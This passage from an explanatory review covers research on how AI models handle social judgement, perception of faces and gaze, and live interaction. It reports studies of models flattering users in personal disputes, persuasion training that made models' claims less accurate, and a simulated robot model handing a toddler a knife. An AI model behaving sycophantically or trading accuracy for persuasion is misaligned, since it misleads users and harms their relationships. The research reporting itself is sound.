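The survey has weaknesses as a standard. On average, 70% of each society's respondents were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. But telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings barely improved its results, so the mismatch probably isn't the main problem. A national average also hides a good deal of disagreement. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that the country and the situation changed judgements more than the age or gender of the people involved, but that people within a single country still disagreed.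 What counts as fair for the siblings may depend more on their family's customs than on where they live.

### One favour, seen from both sides

Two people who share a country and its norms can still disagree about what one of them did for the other. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, using 24 stories about small favours at a Chinese university. In one, it starts to pour after class and a student with an umbrella walks with a student who has none. Each story had four versions, in which the help was ordinary, unusually considerate, urgently needed or not needed at all.

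Half of the 48 students in the study imagined receiving the favours and the other half doing them. On a five-point scale, they rated how willing the helper was, how much the recipient needed the help, how difficult it was to give and how grateful the recipient felt. Twelve models, a flagship and a lighter one from each of six companies, answered the same questions 30 times for every text.

The models distinguished the situations well. The students rated gratitude 1.33 points higher when the help was urgent than when it was unneeded. The models' difference ranged from 1.16 to 1.83 points and was larger than the students' for 11 of the 12 models.

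Most of the models did much worse at reproducing the difference between the two sides. Students who imagined receiving the help rated their gratitude at 4.16, while those who imagined giving it rated the recipient's gratitude at 3.41. The students' gap was about 0.76, and the models' gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.73. Only Doubao-2.1-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came close to the students, and it differed from them on willingness and difficulty. Students in the recipient's role also rated the help 0.54 points harder for the helper than students in the helper's role did. For all 12 models, this gap was 0.25 or less.

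Unfamiliarity with Chinese life doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. The models with the largest and the smallest gaps in gratitude both came from Chinese companies. Translating the stories into English widened the gap in five of the six Chinese companies' models, bringing them closer to the Chinese students. Telling all 12 models to answer as a Chinese university student, from their own genuine impressions, added only 0.10 to the gap on average, against a shortfall of 0.44. The flagship models came closer to the students than the lighter ones did, but with only 12 models, this could be chance. Some models might also have done better if Chen and colleagues hadn't switched off their extended reasoning.

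Failing to copy a human pattern isn't always a fault. If recipients feel as grateful as they say, human helpers underestimate that gratitude, and a model that gave the recipients' figure in either role would judge it more accurately than the helpers do. But an adviser also has to foresee that helper and recipient will see the favour differently. The sister, who gave up three years of weekends, is in the helper's position. If the pattern for shared umbrellas extends to a favour that large, she is probably underestimating her brother's gratitude, and a good adviser would raise that possibility with her.

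### Taking the user's side

Unlike the people in these studies, the sister has a stake in the answer. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* cites an analysis that found that about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages seek personal advice or help with decisions about other people, which is still a large number of messages. Many of those users presumably want to hear that they are in the right, and a model may tell them so. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

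Researchers can measure sycophancy in disputes by comparing a model's verdicts with a community's. On some internet forums, people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In 2021, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi published Scruples, a collection of 32,000 real anecdotes with such community judgements. Researchers can count how often a model excuses writers whom readers blamed. They also need cases in which readers backed the writer, because a model that is bad at judging will make mistakes in both directions, while a sycophantic one will mostly err in the writer's favour.

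Community verdicts have the usual weakness of consensus scoring, and the voters have heard only one side. Another method is to give the same accounts to human advisers and compare how often they and the model endorse what the user did. This shows whether the model flatters users more than people do. But people also flatter one another, especially their friends, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily impartial.

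Researchers can avoid needing a correct verdict by presenting each dispute twice, once from each side, with the facts unchanged. Suppose that exactly one person is in the right in every dispute. An impartial judge will then side with the narrator in one telling and against the narrator in the other, or

50% of all tellings.

A judge who always agrees with the narrator scores 100%. If a model tells the sister that her brother is selfish for refusing to sell, and tells the brother that she is heartless for asking him to, it has given at least one of them bad advice. Both accounts must contain the same facts. Real people describing a quarrel leave out things that would help the other side, so even an impartial listener would agree with the narrator more than half the time.

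Experiments suggest that sycophancy changes what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people either read a hypothetical chat about a conflict or discussed one with a model live. Those who saw sycophantic replies were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who saw non-sycophantic ones, by 28% with the hypothetical chat and 10% with the live one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be part of the reason. A reply could therefore do harm without saying anything false, for example by praising a woman's patience in a dispute with her brother and never mentioning what he might be feeling.

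The smaller figure is probably the better guide to real use, since it comes from actual conversations. Both figures compare two kinds of model, so they don't show whether flattery made people less willing to make peace than before or the other model made them more willing. They also measure intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. Repairing a conflict isn't always right, either. Someone whose partner bullies them may need to hear that they have nothing to apologise for, and a model trained to always recommend reconciliation would give that person bad advice.

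*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for several weeks as they discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model. The chats consistently made them feel good at the time. But the researchers found no increase in their intellectual humility or their connection to the people around them, benefits that support from other people usually brings. They argue that being understood by a machine without effort can raise the standard by which people judge their friends and family. If this is right, some of the harm would come from advice that users liked, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of a chatbot's advice.

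Preference training can produce sycophancy even if nobody intends it. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, and 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side to one that says the other person has a point. A model trained only to give the reply that raters are more likely to prefer would then take the user's side every time. Developers can counteract this by instructing raters to reward candour or by training specifically against flattery.

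Users who rate their own conversations have another disadvantage. The sister would rate the advice before trying it on her brother, and he would never get to rate it.

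## Reading faces, voices and scenes

Almost every test so far has described the scene in words. Suppose the sister asks her brother whether she can take their mother's armchair. He looks at the chair, waits three seconds and says "Take it" in a flat voice, with his arms folded. A transcript would include only the two words, which sound generous. A story could mention the pause, but mentioning it would tell the reader that it matters. A video would also show him scratching his ear and glancing at the kettle, so the viewer would have to work out which details matter.

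A written description needs a lot of detail to make up for this. *AffectWorld* (2026), a test of predicting what happens next in emotional scenes, requires annotators to record shifts of gaze, posture, pauses, tension in the hands, speed of movement, and whether people approach or withdraw. Annotators must also follow one main person and describe others only when they interact with that person. This rule could leave out someone important, such as a relative who stays silent during a family quarrel.

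### From video to judgement

A vision-language model gets from a video to a social judgement in roughly five stages, and it can lose information at each:

1. It receives still frames, often far fewer than the camera recorded.
2. It turns each small patch of a frame into a list of numbers. If an eye covers only a few pixels, the direction of gaze may disappear here.
3. It works out who is where, which way they are facing and whether they are touching.
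4. It picks out the cues that matter.
5. It combines those cues with what it knows about the situation.

The loss at the first stage is easy to calculate. If a system takes a frame every T seconds and a glance lasts a shorter time, d, the chance that any frame catches the glance is

d/T.

At one frame a second, a glance of 0.3 seconds has only a 30% chance of reaching the model at all.

A system that first transcribes speech into text also loses pitch and loudness, and usually timing, so a warm "Take it" and a flat one become identical. A model that processes sound directly can keep these differences, but it still has to learn what they mean.

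People seem to read faces, voices and scenes largely without deliberate thought. McMahon and Isik (2023), in *Seeing social interactions*, argue that the human visual system itself extracts the core parts of an interaction, a process researchers often attribute to higher-level abilities such as theory of mind. If they are right, a model's success with written false-belief stories is weak evidence that it can see that two people are having a conversation.

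### Three-second clips

A Johns Hopkins University study, *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), tested how well models capture what people see in such scenes. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things. At least ten people rated each clip on features such as how close the people in it were, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant and how intense the scene was.

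The researchers fed the clips to each model and recorded the numbers in its internal layers, rather than asking it questions. They used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicted the human ratings from those numbers, then tested the formula on the other 50. A model's score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. A high score means the information needed to predict the ratings is easy to extract from the model.

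The 348 image models received seven frames from each clip, and the researchers averaged the results, which discards the order of events. Eight video models also processed the movement. The language models received only one-sentence captions that people had written after watching the clips.

Of the 30 models with the best average scores, 28 were language models, two were image models and none was a video model. The table compares the language model with the highest average and the image model with the highest average.

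| Feature | Language model (MiniLM) | Image model (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the space | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Intensity | 0.68 | 0.39 |

CLIP captured whether two people were facing each other much better than the language model did, but it was poor at capturing whether they were doing something together. Video models beat image models on average only for ratings of communication, pleasantness and intensity. They did better at predicting brain activity, especially in regions that process movement and bodies. No model matched both people's brain activity and their ratings.

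The language models' lead is less impressive than it looks, because the people who wrote the captions had done the first four stages for them. Those people were told to describe the "actions and interactions" in the clip. Scrambling the word order clearly lowered the scores on only two of the eight features, so the models were mostly responding to which words appeared. A caption containing "talking" reveals the answer about communication, and Garcia and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the language models didn't score higher.

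With only 50 test clips, a measured correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.68. The models were also old at the time of the study, with CLIP dating from 2021 and some of the language models from 2019. The study is good evidence that those vision models lacked social information that people extract in three seconds, but weak evidence about a current chatbot that can watch a clip and answer questions about it.

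### Guessing how a scene ends

In *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, presented at the human-robot interaction conference HRI 2026, a Cornell University team led by María Teresa Parreira showed vision-language models the start of tense scenes. The models predicted whether each scene would end well or badly. In one clip, a toddler carries an overfull cup of coffee, and in another, a humanoid robot tries to jump between blocks. The models then made the same prediction from the faces of people watching those scenes.

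According to Infobae's *Del contexto a los gestos* (2026), the best openly available model judged 70% of the scenes correctly. The best closed model got about 63%, close to the average person's score. Accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8% when the models judged from faces, which is about chance level if good and bad endings were equally common. Some models gave the same answer for every face, so they can't have been using the expressions.

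How well people do from the faces matters for interpreting this. Rambler's *Исследование показало слабое место современных моделей ИИ*, a Russian news report, says that people do much better than the models, but gives no figure. Even a perfect observer could not always tell the ending from a face, because some onlookers show no reaction. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), an earlier collection of onlookers' reactions, contains 2,452 recordings of people watching 46 videos. Some viewers reacted before the accident happened, but others never reacted.

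The faces do contain usable information, though. Infobae reports that the same group had previously trained AI models to predict the endings from onlookers' expressions, so the models that failed were general-purpose ones without that training. The two closed models that Infobae names, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both first appeared in 2024 and have had several successors.

Reading other people's reactions lets someone learn what they missed. A guest who didn't hear the brother's remark can see the sister wince and know that something has gone wrong. A model that understands scenes but not faces would have to hear the remark and know the family well enough to see why it hurt.

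### Seating the guests

A third kind of test requires a model to combine what people tell it with what it sees. In *S3IT* (December 2025), Sun, Yang and colleagues built a simulated town of 59 residents and asked models to seat groups of them in furnished rooms. The model interviews the guests, explores the room through a camera and draws up a seating plan. One guest may want to see the television, another to sit with classmates, and two colleagues may need to be kept apart.

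Three people and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked on the same ten problems:

| Kind of wish | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as a view of the television | 90.6 | 36.3 |
| Social, such as sitting with family | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Avoiding conflicts | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Overall | 84.7 | 41.4 |

The overall scores exaggerate the difference in how many wishes each plan met, because the scoring formula heavily penalises partial success. Meeting half the wishes of a given kind earns about 7 points out of 100, and meeting 80% earns about 58. If a plan did equally well on every kind of wish, Gemini's score of 41 would mean that it met about 73% of them, while a score of 85 would mean about 91%. That gap is still large. Three people, all of them experts, are also too few to represent adults in general.

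The researchers also repeated the test on the full set of 70 problems, giving the models an exact description of each room. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 47.8 to 74.8, and OpenAI's o3 went from 43.1 to 79.8. Most of the shortfall therefore came from working out the room rather than weighing up the guests. But the guests state their wishes when asked, so S3IT doesn't test whether a model can detect an unstated wish, such as that of a guest who says "I don't mind where I sit" while eyeing the door.

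### Whether newer models see better

The clearest comparison between older and newer models concerns gaze. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked which of several objects a person in a picture was looking at, in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. People were right 89% of the time. Of 111 models in the first round of testing, 94 did no better than chance. GPT-5.2 is much newer than GPT-4o but hardly better:

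| Objects to choose from | Guessing | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% | 31% |

Models tend to judge where someone is looking by where the head points. If a man faces his sister but his eyes are on the armchair, such a model would report that he is looking at her. Even GazeLLE, a system built to estimate gaze, fell well short of people on this task, although it had matched them on an established set of internet photographs. Good results on ordinary photographs may not carry over to cases where the head and the eyes point different ways.

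Models also have trouble with the fourth stage, picking out the cues that matter. Human experts scored 89.0 on the body-language test in *Mind the Motions* (2025), while the best vision-language model, OpenAI's o1, scored 45.0. Most models did 30 to 40 points worse at explaining cues that carried no meaning than at explaining meaningful ones, because they kept finding a meaning anyway.

One way around this is to direct the model to the relevant cue. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) does this for a robot that approaches people to collect their rubbish. It directs Gemini 2.5 Flash to moments when a person may have shifted their gaze, then asks the model whether that person wants to interact. This helps only if the designers know in advance which cue will matter.

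Results from 2026 are mixed. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) had Gemini models describe people's emotions as robots handed them objects. The models' descriptions were closer to those of human onlookers than an older kind of image network's were, but they were more positive on average than the onlookers'. Telkom University's *visual language models train robots to read human emotions* (2026) explains that context matters because someone with a furrowed brow may just be concentrating. Onlookers can be wrong too, so matching them is a form of consensus scoring and doesn't prove that a model read the emotion correctly.

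Anticipating behaviour still looks difficult for models. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (September 2026) tested whether they could tell from a robot's camera who was about to interact with it. People did this easily, though not perfectly. The models, which included the recent Qwen3.8-Max, often relied only on whether someone was walking towards the robot, and larger models were not clearly better. These results are preliminary. On CogGym, even the best models also matched people's answers less closely for video than for text.

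*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest Claude models in everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulation. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't show how often this would happen in a home, but the gap between the written and simulated results is a reason not to judge a robot by its written answers.

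A rising multiple-choice score on questions about pictures may also reflect better guessing. For *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), researchers asked people and three models what feeling a group of children shared, judging by their expressions, but withheld the picture. The people said the question was unanswerable, while all three models chose happiness, presumably because children in photographs are usually happy. Anyone reporting progress should therefore include the score without the picture.

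The gap between machines and people has probably narrowed for describing a scene and its general mood. It has barely narrowed for reading gaze, at least up to GPT-5.2, and the studies of gaze and body language don't cover the latest flagship models. It is premature to claim that machines have caught up on tone of voice, because scores for people and 2026 speech models on the same recordings are hard to find.

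### More training or a body

These failures may arise because developers have trained vision models on the wrong things or built them in the wrong way. A model can name the objects in a photograph without keeping track of who is doing what with whom. In SciTechDaily's *AI Fails the Social Test* (2025), the Johns Hopkins researchers suggest that designers modelled these networks on the part of the brain that handles still images, while a different part handles moving social scenes. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) proposes, more specifically, that people rely on the position of bodies in three dimensions and that most vision networks don't capture it.

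The other explanation is that reading people requires a body. Someone who has carried a full cup knows how it starts to spill, and someone whose own throat has tightened may recognise that flat "Take it". On this view, more footage would help only up to a point.

So far the evidence favours the first explanation. The Cornell group's specially trained models learned to use onlookers' faces without having faces themselves. The models in S3IT came close to human scores once they had an accurate description of the room. In the Cornell work, general-purpose models did best at predicting whether the coffee would spill, where bodily experience ought to help most. But none of this shows that training alone can match a perceptive adult. Garcia and colleagues included models trained on video from cameras worn by infants, and these did relatively well but still fell short of people.

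If a model with no body learned from many more rated clips and then matched people on unfamiliar scenes, including ones where the head and eyes point in different directions, that would largely settle that models fall short because of their training and design rather than their lack of a body. Testing the bodily explanation would require robots that spend months among people. Researchers could train one model on everything the robots saw, did and felt, and an otherwise identical model on the video alone. If the first model read new faces and scenes much better, then acting and being touched had taught it something that watching could not.

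## Dealing with people in a live exchange

Most of the tests so far end once the model has answered. In a live exchange, the answer changes the situation. Suppose the sister phones her brother and asks whether he has thought about the valuation. He goes quiet. She had assumed he was ready to talk about money, so she drops the subject and asks how he is managing alone in the house. She has just gone round a loop of four steps:

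1. infer what the other person thinks, feels and wants;
2. act on it;
3. observe the reaction;
4. revise the inference and act again.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define an agent in nearly the same terms, as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, called a harness, which carries out the actions the model chooses, reports the results and calls the model again. The model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed during the exchange, so it has to learn about its partner from the record of what has happened so far.

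The fourth step matters more than it may seem. Suppose a speaker says the right thing in 95% of turns, and mistakes are independent. The chance of getting through 20 turns without a mistake is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If a speaker makes a mistake in 5% of turns but notices and repairs four out of five, only 1% of turns leave damage, and the chance of a 20-turn conversation without lasting damage rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Someone who often says the wrong thing but quickly repairs it may therefore do better with people than someone who makes fewer mistakes but never notices them. A test with fixed questions can't show this difference because it gives no chance to repair a mistake.

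### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models because they test literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do, but not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. Researchers can usually assume that the two go together in people, who tend to act on what they expect. Riemer and colleagues think researchers shouldn't assume this about a language model, which may predict a person's behaviour and choose its own quite separately.

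Their demonstration uses the game of rock, paper, scissors. The partner makes the same move in all 100 rounds, say rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best reply is to play paper every time and collect 100 points. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is

the sum over all rounds of (reward from the best reply − reward actually earned).

A player who picks moves at random averages 0 points, which is a regret of 1 per round. The points in this table follow from the regret figures:

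| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 92 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 93 |

LLAMA-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played nearly at random. Random play is a reasonable strategy against an expert because nobody can exploit it, but it gives up easy wins against someone who always plays rock.

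Better prediction wouldn't have solved the problem. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, what its partner was about to play, the model still lost 0.238 points per round compared with the best reply. The counting program lost about a third as much, even though it had to work out the partner's habits and the scoring rules for itself.

The DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length before answering, did as well as the counting program, even though it was much worse at predicting the partner's moves when asked. So a model can adapt to a partner even if it can't reliably say what the partner will do, and it can also make correct predictions without adapting.

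DeepSeek performed less consistently with partners who answered its moves tit-for-tat. It did very well in a game that rewards coordination, but its regret in the prisoner's dilemma was about 19 times the counting program's. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Real people are more like these partners, since they remember how others have treated them.

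All these models are old, and none was a leading commercial system. Riemer and colleagues also discuss the objection that an adviser only needs to predict, because the user makes the decision, and they accept it for some uses. But giving advice is also an interaction with a person. If a model predicts that the sister will ignore anything that sounds like a lecture and then lectures her, the prediction hasn't helped her.

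### Passing as human

The best-known test of a live exchange is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both hidden, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run three versions of the Turing test. In the first two, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. The third, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), used Turing's original format, in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time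 for five minutes and decided which was the person.

| Year | Partners per judge | Best system | Taken for human | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | one | GPT-4 | 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024 | one | GPT-4 | 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025 | two | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions. In a 2025 Turing test, judges picked LLaMa-3.1 with a persona as the human 56% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split, and picked GPT-4o 21% of the time.

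A persona, which is an instruction to behave like a particular sort of person, makes a great difference in a Turing test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, reports that GPT-4.5 failed the test without one. A chatbot's usual patient and thorough manner shows that it is a machine. That probably explains why GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that does not model what anyone believes or feels. GPT-4o came close to people on written tests of social reasoning, so the ranking in a Turing test can be very different from the ranking in social reasoning.

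If judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they did detect a difference but misread it. GPT-4.5 apparently fitted their idea of a person better than real people did.

That idea rests mainly on manner. In the 2023 test, judges decided mostly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Those who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machine, so experienced judges might well lower the pass rates. Five minutes is also short. A judge typing 40 words a minute without stopping would produce 200 words, split between two partners. (The bet on the Turing test between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor allows hours.)

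Passing a five-minute Turing test is some evidence of social reasoning. The system has to guess what a suspicious stranger will look for, and avoid replies that are tactless or oddly polished enough to be noticed. Many earlier chatbots couldn't do this. But the judge is only looking for evidence of whether the partner is human, so the system doesn't have to comfort anyone, reach an agreement, or deal with the same person again.

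*Identity from the Outside* adds that a convincing invented character is not a copy of a particular person, and that none of these tests measures likeness to a particular person. The sister might mistake a chatbot for a human stranger but never for her brother.

A machine that perfectly imitated an ordinary adult would meet only the lowest standard, that of the median person. A machine with the insight of a great mediator might have to respond less insightfully than it could in order to pass as an ordinary adult.

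In October 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a much larger set of 72,191 "Turing-like tests" covering language and vision tasks, including conversation and picture captioning. How well a system imitated people had little to do with its performance on conventional measures, which is further reason to treat passing as human as a separate skill.

### Conversation and negotiation

To test whether a system can achieve anything in a conversation, researchers have to give it a goal. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this with role play. Two characters, each with a biography and a private goal, meet in a scene such as the sale of a second-hand chair. After the conversation, a human rater or a language model scores each character on seven scales. The goal scale runs from 0 to 10, and the relationship scale runs from −5, for a badly damaged relationship, to 5. The others cover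 believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules and material benefit.

Scoring the relationship separately is a real improvement on asking who won. But the overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, so a high goal score can offset a damaged relationship. Suppose the sister gets nearly everything she wants and her brother stops speaking to her, for a goal score of 9 and a relationship score of −4. In another conversation, she gets less than half of what she wants and they part on better terms than before, for scores of 4 and 1. If the other five scores are equal, both conversations get the same overall score, though most families would not consider them equally good.

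On SOTOPIA's hardest scenes, GPT-4 achieved its goals less fully than people did. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result doesn't show how current models would perform. SOTOPIA's characters also have no past outside their biographies and no future after the scene.

*SI-Bench* (2025) uses real dialogues from a social networking app instead of invented scenes. Leading models analysed the conversations better than a human expert did, but people still wrote better replies. Having the models reason step by step before answering could make their replies worse. A single expert is a weak baseline, and newer models may have closed the gap. Still, the pattern resembles findings from coaching experiments, in which people often understood how someone felt but couldn't put that understanding into words.

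In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata and colleagues had language models play short games repeatedly with one another and with people. In one game, two players want to end up at the same event but prefer different events, so the obvious solution is to take turns choosing. Riemer and colleagues note that GPT-4 took turns only when the prompt made it predict its partner's choice before making its own. That prompt also improved coordination with human players.

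Prompting a model to reason about its partner before acting improved its cooperation with real people. When Riemer and colleagues tried the same prompt on openly available models, it often helped, but a large gap remained between how well the models predicted their partners' moves and how well they played.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the few social skills that researchers can measure by what the other person does. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

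On this task, machines have passed the specialists' standard. This result is stronger than most in this field because the opponents were experts and the outcome was donations that people made after real exchanges. A panel's ratings would be weaker evidence, since a panel might admire an argument that persuades nobody to give.

It is unclear whether language models persuade people by understanding them better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect. The more effective methods worked largely by helping the model produce relevant information quickly, and where they made it more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims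 less accurate.

If the advantage over experts has the same source, it comes mostly from knowledge and speed. A debate champion may need a minute to remember a figure, while a model can produce five at once and doesn't get impatient. That would win arguments about policy without any special insight into the listener. It would probably help the sister less, because her brother already has enough information about the house.

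In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025), Moore and colleagues asked people and OpenAI's o1-preview to steer a simulated target towards a choice by revealing selected facts. People beat the model by about 11 percentage points when they first had to find out what the target knew and wanted. They seemed to realise that they should ask. When persuaders had this information from the start, the model did better than people. The experiment used a single older model and an artificial target, but it separates finding out what someone knows and wants from making a good argument.

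### Creating a belief by acting

Persuaders change beliefs by talking, but people also change them by what they do. Someone who leaves an estate agent's card on the kitchen table has told the family something. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can plan actions that leave others with particular beliefs. The player can move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers and change their settings. One goal has three parts:

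- Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room.
- The laptop is in reception.
- Olivia is in the cafeteria.

The player brings Olivia and the laptop into the break room, sends her to the cafeteria and only then moves the laptop to reception. The player starts with the belief Olivia should end up with and has to arrange events that produce it, which reverses the usual false-belief task of reading a story and working out what a character believes.

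Six models attempted 600 tasks, made from 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each. The scores below are for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. "Answering" means getting every question right about a finished story in which somebody had achieved the goal. Only the models took this version.

| Player | Answering | Acting |
|---|---|---|
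| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four models at acting. It answered every question correctly for 370 tasks but achieved the goal in only 132 of them. GPT-5 was the only model that clearly beat people, and it was about as good at acting as at answering. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it got wrong.

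The model can answer the questions one at a time, but when it has to act, all the goals have to hold at the end, and a late move can undo an earlier one. For example, if Olivia comes back through reception, she sees the laptop and no longer holds the false belief. A low score for acting may therefore reflect poor planning as much as a failure to use what the model knows about Olivia.

The human baseline is not very demanding. The participants were paid online workers, although they first had to pass two simple practice tasks. People did so badly in a text-based pilot that Slater and colleagues had them drag characters around a screen instead, while the models worked in text. But people's results varied less between settings than those of any model that managed more than a handful of the false-belief tasks. GPT-5 seems to have a real ability here, but it depends more on how the situation is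 worded than people's does.

The setting also removes most of what makes people difficult. The characters go wherever the player sends them without question, while a real person sent to the cafeteria for no reason would probably ask why.

### Partners with their own information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places two or more copies of a model in a simulated house. Each copy, or agent, can enter only some of the rooms, knows some things that the others don't and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in while only another can reach that cabinet. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what the others know.

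The researchers first checked that a team could complete each task when every agent had all the information. This removed tasks that were physically too hard, so most remaining failures should come from differences in what each agent knew.

The headline result is stark. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded on any task in all three attempts, yet they answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. But those two figures use different standards. The best hard-task success rate among the models with complete results was Gemini-Pro's 6.7% per attempt, and if attempts were independent, three successes in a row would happen about 0.03% of the time. A score of zero was almost guaranteed. It is fairer to compare single attempts at both, as here for the four models with complete results:

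| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: answering | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The gap between answering questions and acting is still very large on the hard tasks, but on average it disappears on the standard ones, where both Gemini models acted better than they answered. All four models also answered more questions correctly on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, so "hard" evidently refers only to the acting.

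This is partly a result of how Juneja and colleagues made the tasks. An automatic generator wrote them from examples, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This method is good at finding weaknesses and makes the test steadily harder as models improve. But it favors situations in which action fails, so the gap on the hard tasks is a poor estimate of the gap in an ordinary household.

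Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, added gaze, movement and facial expression. Two agents stand in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent, Marie, knows which box holds a reward and has to help or mislead the other. They move, turn and show emotion over ten rounds, and speak in three of them. After the last round, the box nearer to the second agent opens.

None of the 11 vision-language models scored significantly above 50%, which the researchers treat as chance, in any of four conditions. Some agents hardly moved, and others went to the same side regardless of where the reward was. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave clear signals when playing a helpful Marie, but the copy playing her partner did not respond to them. For one model, replacing the picture of the room with a blank image made Marie's movements and gaze considerably more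 informative.

The same team's system, PCM-LLM, reached the intended outcome in 70% to 92% of trials. A separate component in it infers what the other agent believes and chooses actions accordingly. This shows that the game is playable and that linking beliefs to actions by design can work. But the team built PCM-LLM for this kind of embodied social behaviour, while the others were general-purpose models with at most 15 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about today's leading models, and because no people played, it doesn't show how far those models are from human performance.

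### Where correct inferences get lost

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to agents mishandling who knew what. Most of these were failures at ordinary things people do with what they know about each other, rather than subtle misjudgements of another mind.

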